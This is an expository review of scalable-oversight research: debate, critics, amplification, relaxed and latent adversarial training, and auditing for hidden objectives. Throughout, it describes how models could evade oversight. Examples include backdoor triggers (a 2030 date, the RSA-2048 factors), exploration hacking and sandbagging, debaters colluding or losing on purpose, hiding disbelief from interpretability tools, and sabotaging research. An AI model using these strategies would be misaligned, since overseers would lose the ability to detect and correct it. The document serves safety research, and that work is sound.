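In the original experiments on logic and code, the critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones more accurately than the judge could alone. In every pair, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough by itself. The judge also had to check what the critic said. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had done its own checking 82% of the time after reading the author's defense, but only 31% of the time after a debate. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges still did their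 own checking at least 91% of the time.

Even those judges may have relied mainly on the critic, because their scores were within three points of the critic's. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a category that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was "rubber stamping".

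A judge that copies the critic does little harm if the critic is free to agree, as it was here. But if training rewards the critic for every successful objection, as in the DeepMind experiment, the critic could easily exploit such a judge. A commenter on the update made the related objection that the setup sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader".

### Checking the criticism

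Rewarding a critic for accuracy instead of persuasion leaves another loophole. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and give it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had already given each proof a score s, and the critic earned

1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it skips a detail. A critic that gives it 0.5 but reports a nonexistent error still earns the full reward.

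To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the criticisms. It checks whether the flaws exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings, so some of the increase could come from the critic learning to write criticisms that get high ratings without being more accurate.

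The critic then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. That model earned

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high only if the model predicts the critic's verdict and names real flaws. If its proof is worthless, the model can earn 0.24 by saying so and explaining why, but nothing by calling the proof perfect. If the proof is complete and the model says so, it earns 1.

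The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a large search at test time, which generated dozens of proofs per problem and stopped when one passed all 64 checks.

However, if the critic cannot recognize a certain kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one at finding it. Such flaws can also affect training, because in the last two rounds the models labeled new proofs in place of human experts. They labeled a proof correct if repeated checks found no genuine flaw, so the next critic would be trained to accept any flawed proof whose mistakes they always missed. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

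In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when another model used its advice to produce a correct answer. Some versions of this reward made the critic too cautious, so it left wrong answers alone. A version that rewarded corrections more made it too aggressive, and its advice turned right answers into wrong ones. They got better results by first rewarding the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer was right, and only then for useful advice. Both rewards required known answers.

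### A critic weaker than the learner

A critic might not need to know more than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used weak models to comment on a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. For example, the critic might point out a missing condition without knowing the solution.

The method kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. It then trained the strong model to respond without the critique as if it had seen it. This is distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities, so the critic receives no reward. The method also depends on checking the revised answers, which would be impossible for the questions that most need oversight.

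A Phi-4 model with 14 billion parameters improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, after training with critiques from one with 3.8 billion. A small Qwen model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 difficult science questions but fell back to 39.3% by the last round of training. The 42.7% comes from the best round, chosen by its score on those same questions, so it may overstate the gain.

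Jin and colleagues also tested critiques without training. They compared the weak model's usual critiques with critiques they had selected for having turned right answers into wrong ones. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Test | No critique | Usual critiques | Harmful critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

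Harmful critiques eliminated the entire gain on the science questions but left most of it intact on IFEval, which suggests that much of the IFEval improvement came from having a chance to revise.

### Mostly tests of critique alone

None of the four studies combines critique with splitting a question into subquestions.

| Study | Was the task split? | What the critic was rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
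| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | No | Persuading the judge that Alice is wrong |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Nothing, since they trained no models |
| Shao and colleagues | Not the proofs, but the researchers separated finding flaws from checking them | Giving the right score and naming real flaws |
| Jin and colleagues | No | Nothing, since only the strong model learned from the critiques |

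Shao and colleagues come close to combining decomposition with critique, because checking one alleged flaw is easier than checking a whole proof. But the critic still has to read the whole proof to find the flaw. Guan and Hou trained models with both methods together, in prover-estimator debate, but neither the prover nor the estimator learned much.

In all four studies, the judge or critic could also read the complete solution. Decomposition is meant for work too large to read in full, so these results provide little evidence about whether critique would still help with such work.

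### What training fails to find

The theorems about debate describe what happens when both sides play well, but in training, even a dominant strategy gets no reward until a model tries it. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic finds a decisive objection in one of every 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts per problem. The objection then appears for fewer than 1% of problems, and even then the judge has to recognize it.

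A stronger opponent can make good play more rewarding, but it can also overwhelm the judge. In the DeepMind experiments, critics that did not train with Alice helped little or not at all, so Bob had to improve with her while the judge stayed the same. Without the word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge faster than Alice could learn to answer him.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that debaters can fail to learn even in a very simple game. The debaters, Alice and Bob, are given a question with two possible answers, and Alice can support either answer with one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the true answer whatever Bob says, and the other makes the judge accept Bob's answer. Neither debater knows which argument has which effect.

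A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees with her, the judge does too, so Alice wins, has no reason to change, and stays wrong. Bob should object, but an objective that counts only his worst-case losses doesn't require him to, because in the worst case Alice always has the strong argument and he loses every round whatever he says.

Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. Bob can keep his regret at zero by always objecting. Alice then tries something else whenever she loses, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts.

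In another example, debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Some questions in this example have an obvious answer, but Alice has to guess which argument the judge will accept, so she may lose half the time even when she is right. Because the worst case is already that bad, she can also keep guessing on an easier question, whose answer she could have learned after one round, and still meet the objective. The example therefore shows that minimizing worst-case regret doesn't require Alice to learn, but it doesn't show that opponents can't learn.

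### A few wrong verdicts

The judge's mistakes can also multiply. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a reliable judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, in some cases every learning method makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a method that keeps the expected number below 16kd.

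In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess, and over time its error rate approaches the share of those answers that are wrong. Debaters see only the verdict on one exchange of arguments, so they can't tell whether they had the wrong answer, chose a bad argument or were misjudged. In one of the paper's examples, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, they make at least 150 mistakes.

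Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples as worst cases, and a language model may learn more easily. But the wrong verdicts in the last example occur at random, which casts some doubt on the hope that random errors cancel out over a long training run.

### What a safety case would need

That hope appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch's setting is an AI company whose AI agent does research in an isolated data center. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data center. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

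The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached something close to the global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The claim about error rates depends on prover-estimator debate and on judges without large systematic biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to achieve. The last claim would not hold if a single wrong action could cause a disaster, so the argument does not apply in such settings.

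Training matters most for the claim about the global equilibrium. At a global equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its behavior in any way, while at a local one this is true only of slight changes. Rewards that have leveled off are evidence only of a local equilibrium. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, both debaters seemed to stop improving while Alice's accuracy was still below what training on correct answers achieved.

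Training could stall by chance, but Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a behavior so that training cannot reinforce it. Bob might withhold a strong argument against Alice's answer because he doesn't want people to learn of it. Alice's reward would stay high, and the debate would look finished.

The DeepMind team tested a mild form of resistance by telling Alice to give wrong answers. After training, Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. But a prompt is much easier to overcome than a learned goal. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that models they had set up to underperform on some topics recovered more slowly with weaker judges or longer debates.

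Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. They think this is an easier target than detecting scheming, which is hard to define. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, he has probably not been missing a much better strategy. But her reward would also stay high if Bob held back during this extra training. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable guarantees, and that a strong safety case of this kind is not currently possible.

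## Amplification with adversarial training

Amplification trains a model, M, to match Amp(M), a person answering questions with M's help. If training goes well, M answers the questions that come up in training as the assisted person would. It could still answer a rare question very differently, and even one such answer might cause a disaster.

In episode 17 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Ziegler follows Christiano in dividing the difficulty of alignment into two problems. The first is that people struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones, so they can't give accurate rewards. Amplification addresses this. The second is that even perfect rewards can produce a model that only appears aligned in training and fails later. Adversarial training addresses this second problem by having an adversary search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, then penalizing the misbehavior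 in training.

### Failures that testing can't reach

Nobody can prevent all of a model's mistakes, so *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) requires only that the model, M, always behave acceptably. Christiano defined acceptable behavior by two conditions: people could be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing. For example, if M reviews code changes for a bank, overlooking a bug is acceptable, but knowingly approving a change that diverts customers' money is not.

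Ordinary testing gives some assurance if M's failures are random and its work resembles its training. Suppose M has behaved acceptably n times in a row, and the developers began with no opinion about its failure rate. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m uses is then

m/(m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable reviews, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 reviews and about 50% over the next million. If serious harm requires two failures, its chance is roughly the square of these figures, or 0.01% and 25%.

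These figures are meaningless if M can distinguish training from real use. For example, M might approve harmful changes only when the date in its input is 2030. An adversary could fake the date, but M's trigger could be something harder to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate about primes. The adversary can't write that input without factoring the number, but somebody may eventually publish the factors, and the trigger could then appear in real use. Hubinger's other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not have shown that the trigger was possible.

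Even without such tricks, an adversary will miss some failures that appear in real use. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 16th would then take about 18 hours and the 30th about 34 years.

### Describing an input without writing it

Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough. This is the relaxation in relaxed adversarial training, and the description is called a pseudo-input. The assisted person then has to work out what M would do with such an input. In Hubinger's version, each round of training goes as follows:

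1. The adversary describes a kind of input, α, on which M might act unacceptably.
2. The overseer estimates how likely an input of that kind is in real use.
3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to act unacceptably if it receives one.
4. Training penalizes M by the product of the two estimates.

Amp(M) fills both roles. The person asks M for a dangerous kind of input, and then asks M further questions to estimate the probabilities.

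Christiano wanted to restrict what the adversary could describe, because otherwise it could answer "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", and no model could be expected to behave well on those. Hubinger allows any description, because a description that never applies in practice has a probability near zero and adds almost nothing to the penalty.

This moves the difficulty to the overseer. The adversary could say only "an input on which M acts unacceptably", and the overseer would have to estimate the whole risk with no help. Hubinger still sees reason to keep the adversary, because developers can require descriptions in a form that is easy to check and reward the adversary directly for descriptions that raise the estimated risk.

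### Two versions of a code reviewer

In the combined method, M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) estimates. Hubinger gives this joint objective in words. With a weight λ for the second part, it is

loss = imitation error + λ · P(α) · P(unacceptable | α).

Suppose training could produce either of two versions of the bank's reviewer. One approves harmful changes in some inputs dated 2030. The other does not, but it imitates the assisted person slightly less well. The adversary gives the description "inputs dated 2030", and the overseer expects such inputs to make up 5% of real use. All the numbers are invented.

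| Version | Imitation error | Chance of an unacceptable act, if dated 2030 | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.30 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Without it | 0.33 | 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Imitation alone favors the dangerous version. The joint loss with λ = 1 also favors it, because the penalty of 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 is smaller than the difference in imitation error. Training favors the safe version only when λ is above about 1.5.

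A rarer trigger needs a much larger weight. If only one input in a million contained it, λ would have to be about 75,000. Rare triggers are the main reason for the penalty, so the weight has to reflect both how bad the outcome would be and how often it would happen. Hubinger suggests replacing the probability with an expectation, so that worse actions count for more.

The penalty can also understate the risk, because it is only the probability that an input fits the description and M acts unacceptably on it. If the reviewer had a second trigger that the description didn't cover, present in 1% of inputs and effective half the time, the true risk would be 0.025 while the penalty stayed at 0.02. The adversary would turn to the second trigger only after training had weakened the first.

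### Occasional checks or a constant penalty

*An overview of 11 proposals* compares this method with a simpler one, in which the overseer inspects M each time developers update the version of Amp(M) that M imitates. The overseer uses interpretability tools and adversarial attacks to look for deception, and stops training if they find any.

If developers inspect M only occasionally, it could become deceptive between inspections and hide this at the next one. A penalty applied throughout training could steer M away from deception before it starts. This requires far more oversight, but it also trains M to pass inspection, so developers are less likely to end up with a capable model that never passes.

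The drawback is that M might learn to pass without being safe. Penalizing misbehavior that a monitor can see sometimes teaches a model to hide it. A commenter on the 2019 post raised this concern, and Hubinger replied that the penalty only has to work until M would otherwise become deceptive. Until then, M isn't trying to fool anyone, so the problem is ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger considers solvable.

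That may be too optimistic, because training can lead M to exploit an overseer's blind spots even if M doesn't intend to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research group FAR.AI, argues that a helper is more likely to be exploited when it supplies the training signal. Even superhuman game-playing systems have proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, so a more capable overseer might not be more robust.

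Christiano was also wary of training against whatever inspection finds, because many rounds of this could remove only the failures that people understand. Unless developers have great confidence in their tools, Christiano thinks they should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This favors keeping some checks out of training, so that passing them is still evidence of safety.

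### Imitation or approval

Developers could have the assisted person rate M's answers and train M to get high ratings, rather than training M to give the same answer as that person. In the bank example, the person would read M's review of a code change instead of writing one for M to copy.

Approval lets M use ideas that no person would have had, provided people can recognize good ones. It may also make training more efficient if people can evaluate a review more easily than write it. But M also earns approval for ideas that only sound good. Developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, approval may look like the better method until then.

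With perfect training, the two methods also lead to different results: imitation produces HCH, which contains only people, while approval produces a tree that alternates people and models. The newest model in the tree is trained to get the approval of a person who consults an older model, which was trained to get the approval of a person consulting a still older one. Showing that this tree is safe would require analyzing all of its models, any of which may have learned to game its ratings.

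This matters for the second protection because the person relies on M to oversee M. If M has learned that its reviews get higher ratings when they leave out awkward details, it may also leave out awkward details about itself when the person asks how it would behave in 2030. If the person also inspects M's internal computation, M may learn to make that computation harder to read. Hubinger therefore expects approval to make M more prone to deception, though approval could have the opposite effect if it made M a more helpful assistant and so a better overseer.

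Approval-based training avoids most of this if the person first decides on an answer without seeing M's, and then rates M by how close its answer is to their own. In the limit this leads back to HCH, but M no longer gets credit for ideas the person would not have had.

### An overseer built from the model it oversees

Amp(M) is a person assisted by M. If M is trying to deceive the person, they are relying on M to help detect its own deception. Hubinger's 2019 post divides this difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable when M isn't, and the oversight problem is how an acceptable Amp(M) could make an unacceptable model acceptable.

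Anthropic described a similar dependence in 2025 in using AI models for alignment research. If those models are misaligned in ways that motivate sabotage, developers will either lose their best tools or trust them and fail to notice the damage.

To address the recursion problem, Hubinger suggests that the person use an older version of M that the developers already trust. Suppose a new version needs 1,000 training steps before it can fool a person assisted by the old one. A person assisted by version 5,000 could then safely check version 5,999. If version 5,999 is unacceptable, they check a version halfway between the two and keep halving the interval. About ten checks would find where the problem began, and developers could retrain from just before that point. But nobody knows how to tell whether the safe interval is 1,000 steps or 100. The search could also miss a fault that appears and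 then disappears.

A commenter on *An overview of 11 proposals* described another way this could fail. M suddenly realizes that its goals differ from people's and decides to hide this. The person asks the previous version of M to examine it, but while doing so, the previous version realizes the same thing and makes the same decision. Hubinger answered that the previous version was then already unsafe, because it needed only more information to become deceptive. The overseer has to catch this too, which Hubinger agreed could be quite difficult.

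The overseer doesn't have to prove that M is dangerous, which makes the oversight problem look easier at first. They are unsure by default, and M receives a penalty unless it is transparent enough for them to rule out a failure. But if they give any model they can't understand a 1% chance of acting unacceptably, and developers require less than 0.01%, then honest models they can't understand will fail along with deceptive ones.

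The approach then depends on whether training can find a model that is capable, acceptable and able to show that it is acceptable, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition. The overseer would have to know more about M than M does, at least on the questions that matter for oversight. Decomposition could help by splitting one hard question about M into many easier ones. If the question can't be split that way, the adversarial protection fails for the same reason that amplification does.

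Using a separate adversary would make the two protections more independent. Developers would then have to ensure that the adversary was safe, which might be easier if it had a narrow task and little data about the world. Hubinger suggests a theorem prover that looks for the most likely assumptions under which M would act unacceptably. The person would still need M's help to estimate the probabilities.

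### Looking for myopia instead of deception

Hubinger argues that an overseer who is handed an arbitrary model and must determine whether it is deceptive has already lost. It may be easier to check for myopia throughout training. In amplification, a myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer. A deceptive model chooses answers for their later consequences, such as staying in use. The model would have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, so the overseer could intervene when it stopped being myopic. Market making relies on a similar check.

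Myopia may well be an easier target, since the overseer doesn't have to identify a hidden goal or guess its trigger. But the overseer can't check for it by reading M's answers. A model reviewing code may report a bug because the assisted person would, or to help it stay in use until 2030. The review is the same in both cases, so the overseer has to look inside the model.

M can reason about the future and still be myopic, because the people it imitates care about consequences. A code reviewer, for example, has to think about what a change will do next month. The overseer therefore has to tell whether M is predicting what a person would conclude or choosing its own answer for its effects. Researchers would also need a precise definition of that difference before anyone could enforce it during training.

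### Choosing which subquestions to check

In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (Hubinger, 2019), the adversary has a more modest task. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for amplification. Here the adversary predicts which subquestions M will answer badly, so that people can spend their time on those:

1. A person splits a question into two subquestions.
2. The adversary predicts how well M would answer each.
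3. M answers the one it should do better on. The other goes back to the person, who answers it or splits it again.
4. The person combines the two answers, or asks two more subquestions if they still can't answer.

M learns from what the person did at each step, and the adversary learns to predict M's errors. Some randomness in choosing which subquestions go to people means they sometimes check ones M was expected to get right. Suppose M can add up the costs of a transit system but guesses what maintenance will cost. The adversary should learn to send the maintenance question to the person and leave the addition to M.

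A commenter proposed letting the adversary send the person neither, one or both subquestions, depending on how reliable M seems. That would save human work when M can already answer both.

The adversary could also help people find errors after training. If an answer rests on a balanced binary tree with 1,024 questions at the bottom, a person reading the whole tree has to check at least 1,024 answers. A perfect adversary would lead them to a wrong answer in ten steps, each a choice between two branches.

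Recursive debate uses the same shortcut, and obfuscated arguments defeat it in both cases because an adversary that doesn't know which branch contains the flaw can only guess.

Hubinger lists three ways in which the adversary could make amplification less safe:

- Either M or the adversary could become much stronger than the other. Letting each consult the other might prevent this.
- If both had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a certain question from ever reaching a person.
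- Even without cooperation, M could wait for a signal that the adversary can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

Hubinger had no solution for the last two and said the proposal was not a way to build safe advanced AI. The proposal gets more use out of human feedback, but nothing checks M's answers to questions that never come up in training.

### Debate as an extra reward

Irving gives an intuitive reason why debate could do better than amplification. People may not know which subquestion would expose a flaw, but in debate an opponent looks for it. Irving also expects debate to need less depth, because it can handle claims with many parts. For example, amplification with two subquestions at a time needs ten levels to check 1,024 items. A debater could list all 1,024 at once, and the opponent could dispute one in the first round.

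*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) combines the two methods in one training objective. A model, M, argues against a copy of itself, and each side includes its best answer. A person reads the arguments, consults M, and decides on an answer. M then learns to imitate that answer and receives a reward for winning the debate. If developers gradually reduce the weight on imitation to zero, the method becomes ordinary debate.

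According to a reply to a reader's question, adding reinforcement learning brings amplification closer to debate because, in the usual version of amplification with rewards, M offers two answers and the person asks M subquestions to decide which is better. This is already much like a debate, except that the person has to think of the questions.

The person's assistant also needs to stay as knowledgeable as the system it helps oversee. Christiano imagines developers training an agent by reinforcement learning and, alongside it, a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows". The two would improve together, so a strong agent would never have a weak overseer.

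The combination could fix decompositions that miss a flaw the debaters know about. But it also rewards M for persuading the person, which brings back the problems of approval that pure imitation would have avoided. Irving and Christiano may not see this as a great loss, because Irving wrote that neither wanted to rely heavily on amplification being free of such rewards. The debate reward also does little about rare triggers, because debaters argue about the questions they receive in training.

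### Attacking the model from inside

Developers have mostly tested adversarial training without amplification. Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to stop a model from continuing short pieces of fiction with text in which someone gets injured. They trained a classifier to recognize injuries and set it to reject doubtful continuations. On ordinary story openings, this reduced harmful continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

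The team then trained the classifier on examples that people had written to fool it. This made new ones only about twice as hard to find, whereas the filter had made average behavior about 800 times safer. A capable model in real use may meet so many situations that doubling the difficulty makes little difference.

Latent adversarial training is the closest thing to relaxed adversarial training that researchers have built. The adversary doesn't write or describe an input. It changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers, called activations, to make the model fail, and training teaches the model to behave well despite the change. If h stands for the activations at one layer and δ for the change, training looks for the model that minimizes

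max loss(h + δ), over all δ no larger than a set limit.

Letting the adversary change M's activations could help with triggers that nobody can produce. To misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, M has to multiply them, compare the product with RSA-2048, and pass the result to later layers. An adversary that can't factor the number might still be able to switch on the activations that represent "the factors are correct". M would then misbehave in training, where developers can penalize it.

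Christiano's reason to expect such signals is that a model gets its abilities from training, so any part that could carry out a clever betrayal must already be doing something in training. The adversary may only need to change the conditions under which that part acts. This is less likely to work for a model that would turn against people only after learning something new or thinking for longer, because it may not yet have a signal to switch on.

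Experiments on vision, language understanding and text generation found that latent adversarial training can make models more robust to failures even without examples of the inputs that cause them. This supports the idea that attacking a model's internal computation can expose failures that searching over inputs would miss.

But the method replaces only the adversary, and has no overseer to estimate whether any real input could produce the altered activations. If the limit on δ is too low, the adversary may be unable to switch on the trigger, but if it is too high, the adversary can make any model fail, and training wastes effort on situations that can't occur. Developers also need a loss that detects bad behavior. A classifier can supply one for injuries in a story, but developers would still need something like Amp(M) to judge a code change whose harm no person can see.

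The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to develop mathematical tools that describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains. Developers could then detect deception and reward hacking early and train against them. ARC's plan also needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs. This function can be far too slow for everyday use, so amplification could supply the scores even though it relies on a large, slow tree of assisted people. The scores would be only as good as the decompositions those people found.

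## Debate with interpretability tools

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer who can find out how a model would behave. Debate could give part of that job to the opponent, who has a strong reason to look for trouble. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater should see the other's past activations. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Hubinger developed the idea into a design with three parts:

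1. A model, Alice, trains to win debates against a copy of itself, Bob, before a human judge.
2. Each debater can cross-examine saved copies of the other, and the judge sees the answers.
3. Each debater can also inspect those copies with interpretability tools, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deception or other dangerous reasoning.

Alice chooses which answer to defend, so she should choose the one most likely to win. After training, developers ask only for her opening position.

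*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also suggests having debaters use interpretability tools to argue that an opponent is lying. But no published experiment appears to have given debaters or critics access to an opponent's internals. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that inspect a model without debating it.

### A feature offered as evidence

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a code change that rounds transfers to the nearest cent is safe. Both debaters can use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept.

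Alice says the change is safe because the leftover fractions of a cent go to an account the bank owns. Bob takes a copy of Alice saved when she made that claim and asks it who owns the account. The copy says the bank does. Bob then inspects the copy and reports that feature 4127 was highly active during this answer. He says the feature marks statements the model believes are false. Alice replies that it only marks the topic of fraud, which comes up in any security review at a bank.

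The judge can't settle this by looking at the activations. Hubinger does not spell out how a judge would check such evidence, but Bob could split his accusation into subclaims, as in recursive debate:

| Bob's subclaim | How the judge could check it |
|---|---|
| The feature was active when the copy answered | Run the tool again and read the number |
| It marks statements the model believes are false | Compare its activity on simple truths and simple falsehoods |
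| The claim about the account activated it | Substitute an account the bank certainly owns and see whether the activity falls |
| It affected the answer | Switch it off and ask the copy again |

Alice disputes that the feature marks false statements, so they next debate what it represents. She points to true statements about fraud. If the feature is active on those too, Bob's accusation fails.

A claim about the whole network is harder to split. Suppose Alice says that nothing in her network of 800,000 features is planning to mislead the judge. Halving the set of features 20 times would reach a single feature, but Bob has to know which half to dispute each time. A plan to mislead might also consist of many features that each look harmless, in which case splitting the network would hide the plan from both Bob and the judge.

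Inspection might still help against obfuscated arguments. Alice may know that her conclusion is false even when neither debater can find the false step. Bob would not need to find the step if he could show that she disbelieves the conclusion. But if a tool could show this reliably, developers could use it to check whether the model believes each answer, and might not need the debate.

### What an activation proves

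Even a good test for disbelief can mislead a judge. Suppose feature 4127 is active for 95% of the model's lies and 5% of its sincere statements. If Alice lies in one claim out of ten, the chance that she is lying when the feature is active is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 68%.

If Alice lies in only one claim out of 100, the chance is 16%. The judge therefore needs to know how often she lies, which is what the inspection was supposed to reveal.

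Bob also chooses which feature to mention. If one feature in 10,000 looks incriminating by chance, he has about 80 to choose from in a network with 800,000 features. Even if he proved that Alice disbelieves her claim, the claim could still be true, because she could be wrong about who owns the account.

A layperson can check an inference by its form alone, as Irving and colleagues hope, only if the debaters agree on its premises. A judge who knows no category theory can accept that "the free functor" is unique if both debaters accept the premises that imply it. But Alice and Bob disagree about a premise, the meaning of feature 4127, so the judge needs someone trustworthy to run an experiment. A judge who can't check the readings may trust Bob, like the judges who relied on the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

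### Insincerity on both sides

Hubinger's first objection is that the design requires some deception. Bob has to defend the second most likely answer, so he must make arguments he doesn't believe. If the judge penalized every sign of disbelief, Bob would lose for doing what the design requires.

Penalizing disbelief could also teach Bob to hide it, and Alice would learn to do the same because they are the same model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that training against interpretability tools makes them unreliable for later safety checks, so developers would again have to keep some checks out of training.

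Hubinger suggests requiring only per-episode myopia, which rules out planning beyond the present debate. This would allow Bob's insincerity, though Hubinger thinks such myopia might be hard to enforce. Developers could instead let Bob agree with Alice when he finds nothing wrong. He would no longer have to be insincere, but he might also put less effort into looking for flaws.

Alice may also be insincere, even though she chooses her own position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept only questions on which every model took a consistent side across rewordings. They then gave each model a description of a judge that suggested a view opposite to its own, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to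 the judge's side, but seldom switched without a description of the judge.

The models won more often when they argued for their own views. This supports the hope that lying is a disadvantage, but the judge, another language model, may have shared the debaters' opinions, since it chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated the arguments debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant, so insincere arguments won't necessarily sound worse to a judge.

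### Learning to catch a liar

Hubinger's other objection concerns training. Debaters have to learn how to inspect a model, what bad behavior to look for, and that inspecting the model can win debates. Practice at catching deception seems to require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create.

Researchers now deliberately create deceptive models by training them to have a harmless or mildly harmful behavior and to deny it. Debaters could practice on these models, but they might learn to recognize traces of the artificial training and still miss deception that arose in some other way.

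Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which successful training makes both debaters honest, they forget how to expose lies because there are none, and they then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a collection of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

Inspection also lets Alice win by having activations that mislead Bob. Irving and colleagues want training to treat her past activations as fixed when it calculates how to improve her play, so that it does not adjust them for their effect on Bob. But reinforcement learning could still favor misleading activations if they happen to appear in games Alice wins.

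### Two copies of one model

Debate works best if the opponents are equally strong. Using the same weights for both is an easy way to achieve this, but it also gives them the same blind spots. If training has taught the model that moving customers' money into a "reserve account" is normal, Alice would not be lying if she called a code change that does this safe. Her activations may contain no sign of disbelief, and Bob will see nothing suspicious in the code either.

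The copies might also cooperate. Since they have the same weights, evidence that Alice has a dangerous goal is evidence that Bob has it too. If Bob wanted to protect that goal, he could lose the debate on purpose instead of reporting what he found. If he were myopic, caring only about winning the current debate, he would report it.

The main defense against collusion is that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but without an independent definition of honesty, the two could agree on lies that sound consistent. A strong enough debater might also hack the debate software so that both always win. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes colluding debaters as a single agent with a goal other than truthful argument, and warns that debate's safety guarantees could then fail. Neither work measures how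 often debaters collude.

*AI safety via market making* notes that developers could also add a separate overseer to ordinary debate.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a goal related to reward hacking and to conceal it. Three of four human teams found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

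Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that attempted the same challenge. The agent could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to finding the goal. But it also used this challenge while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other challenges.

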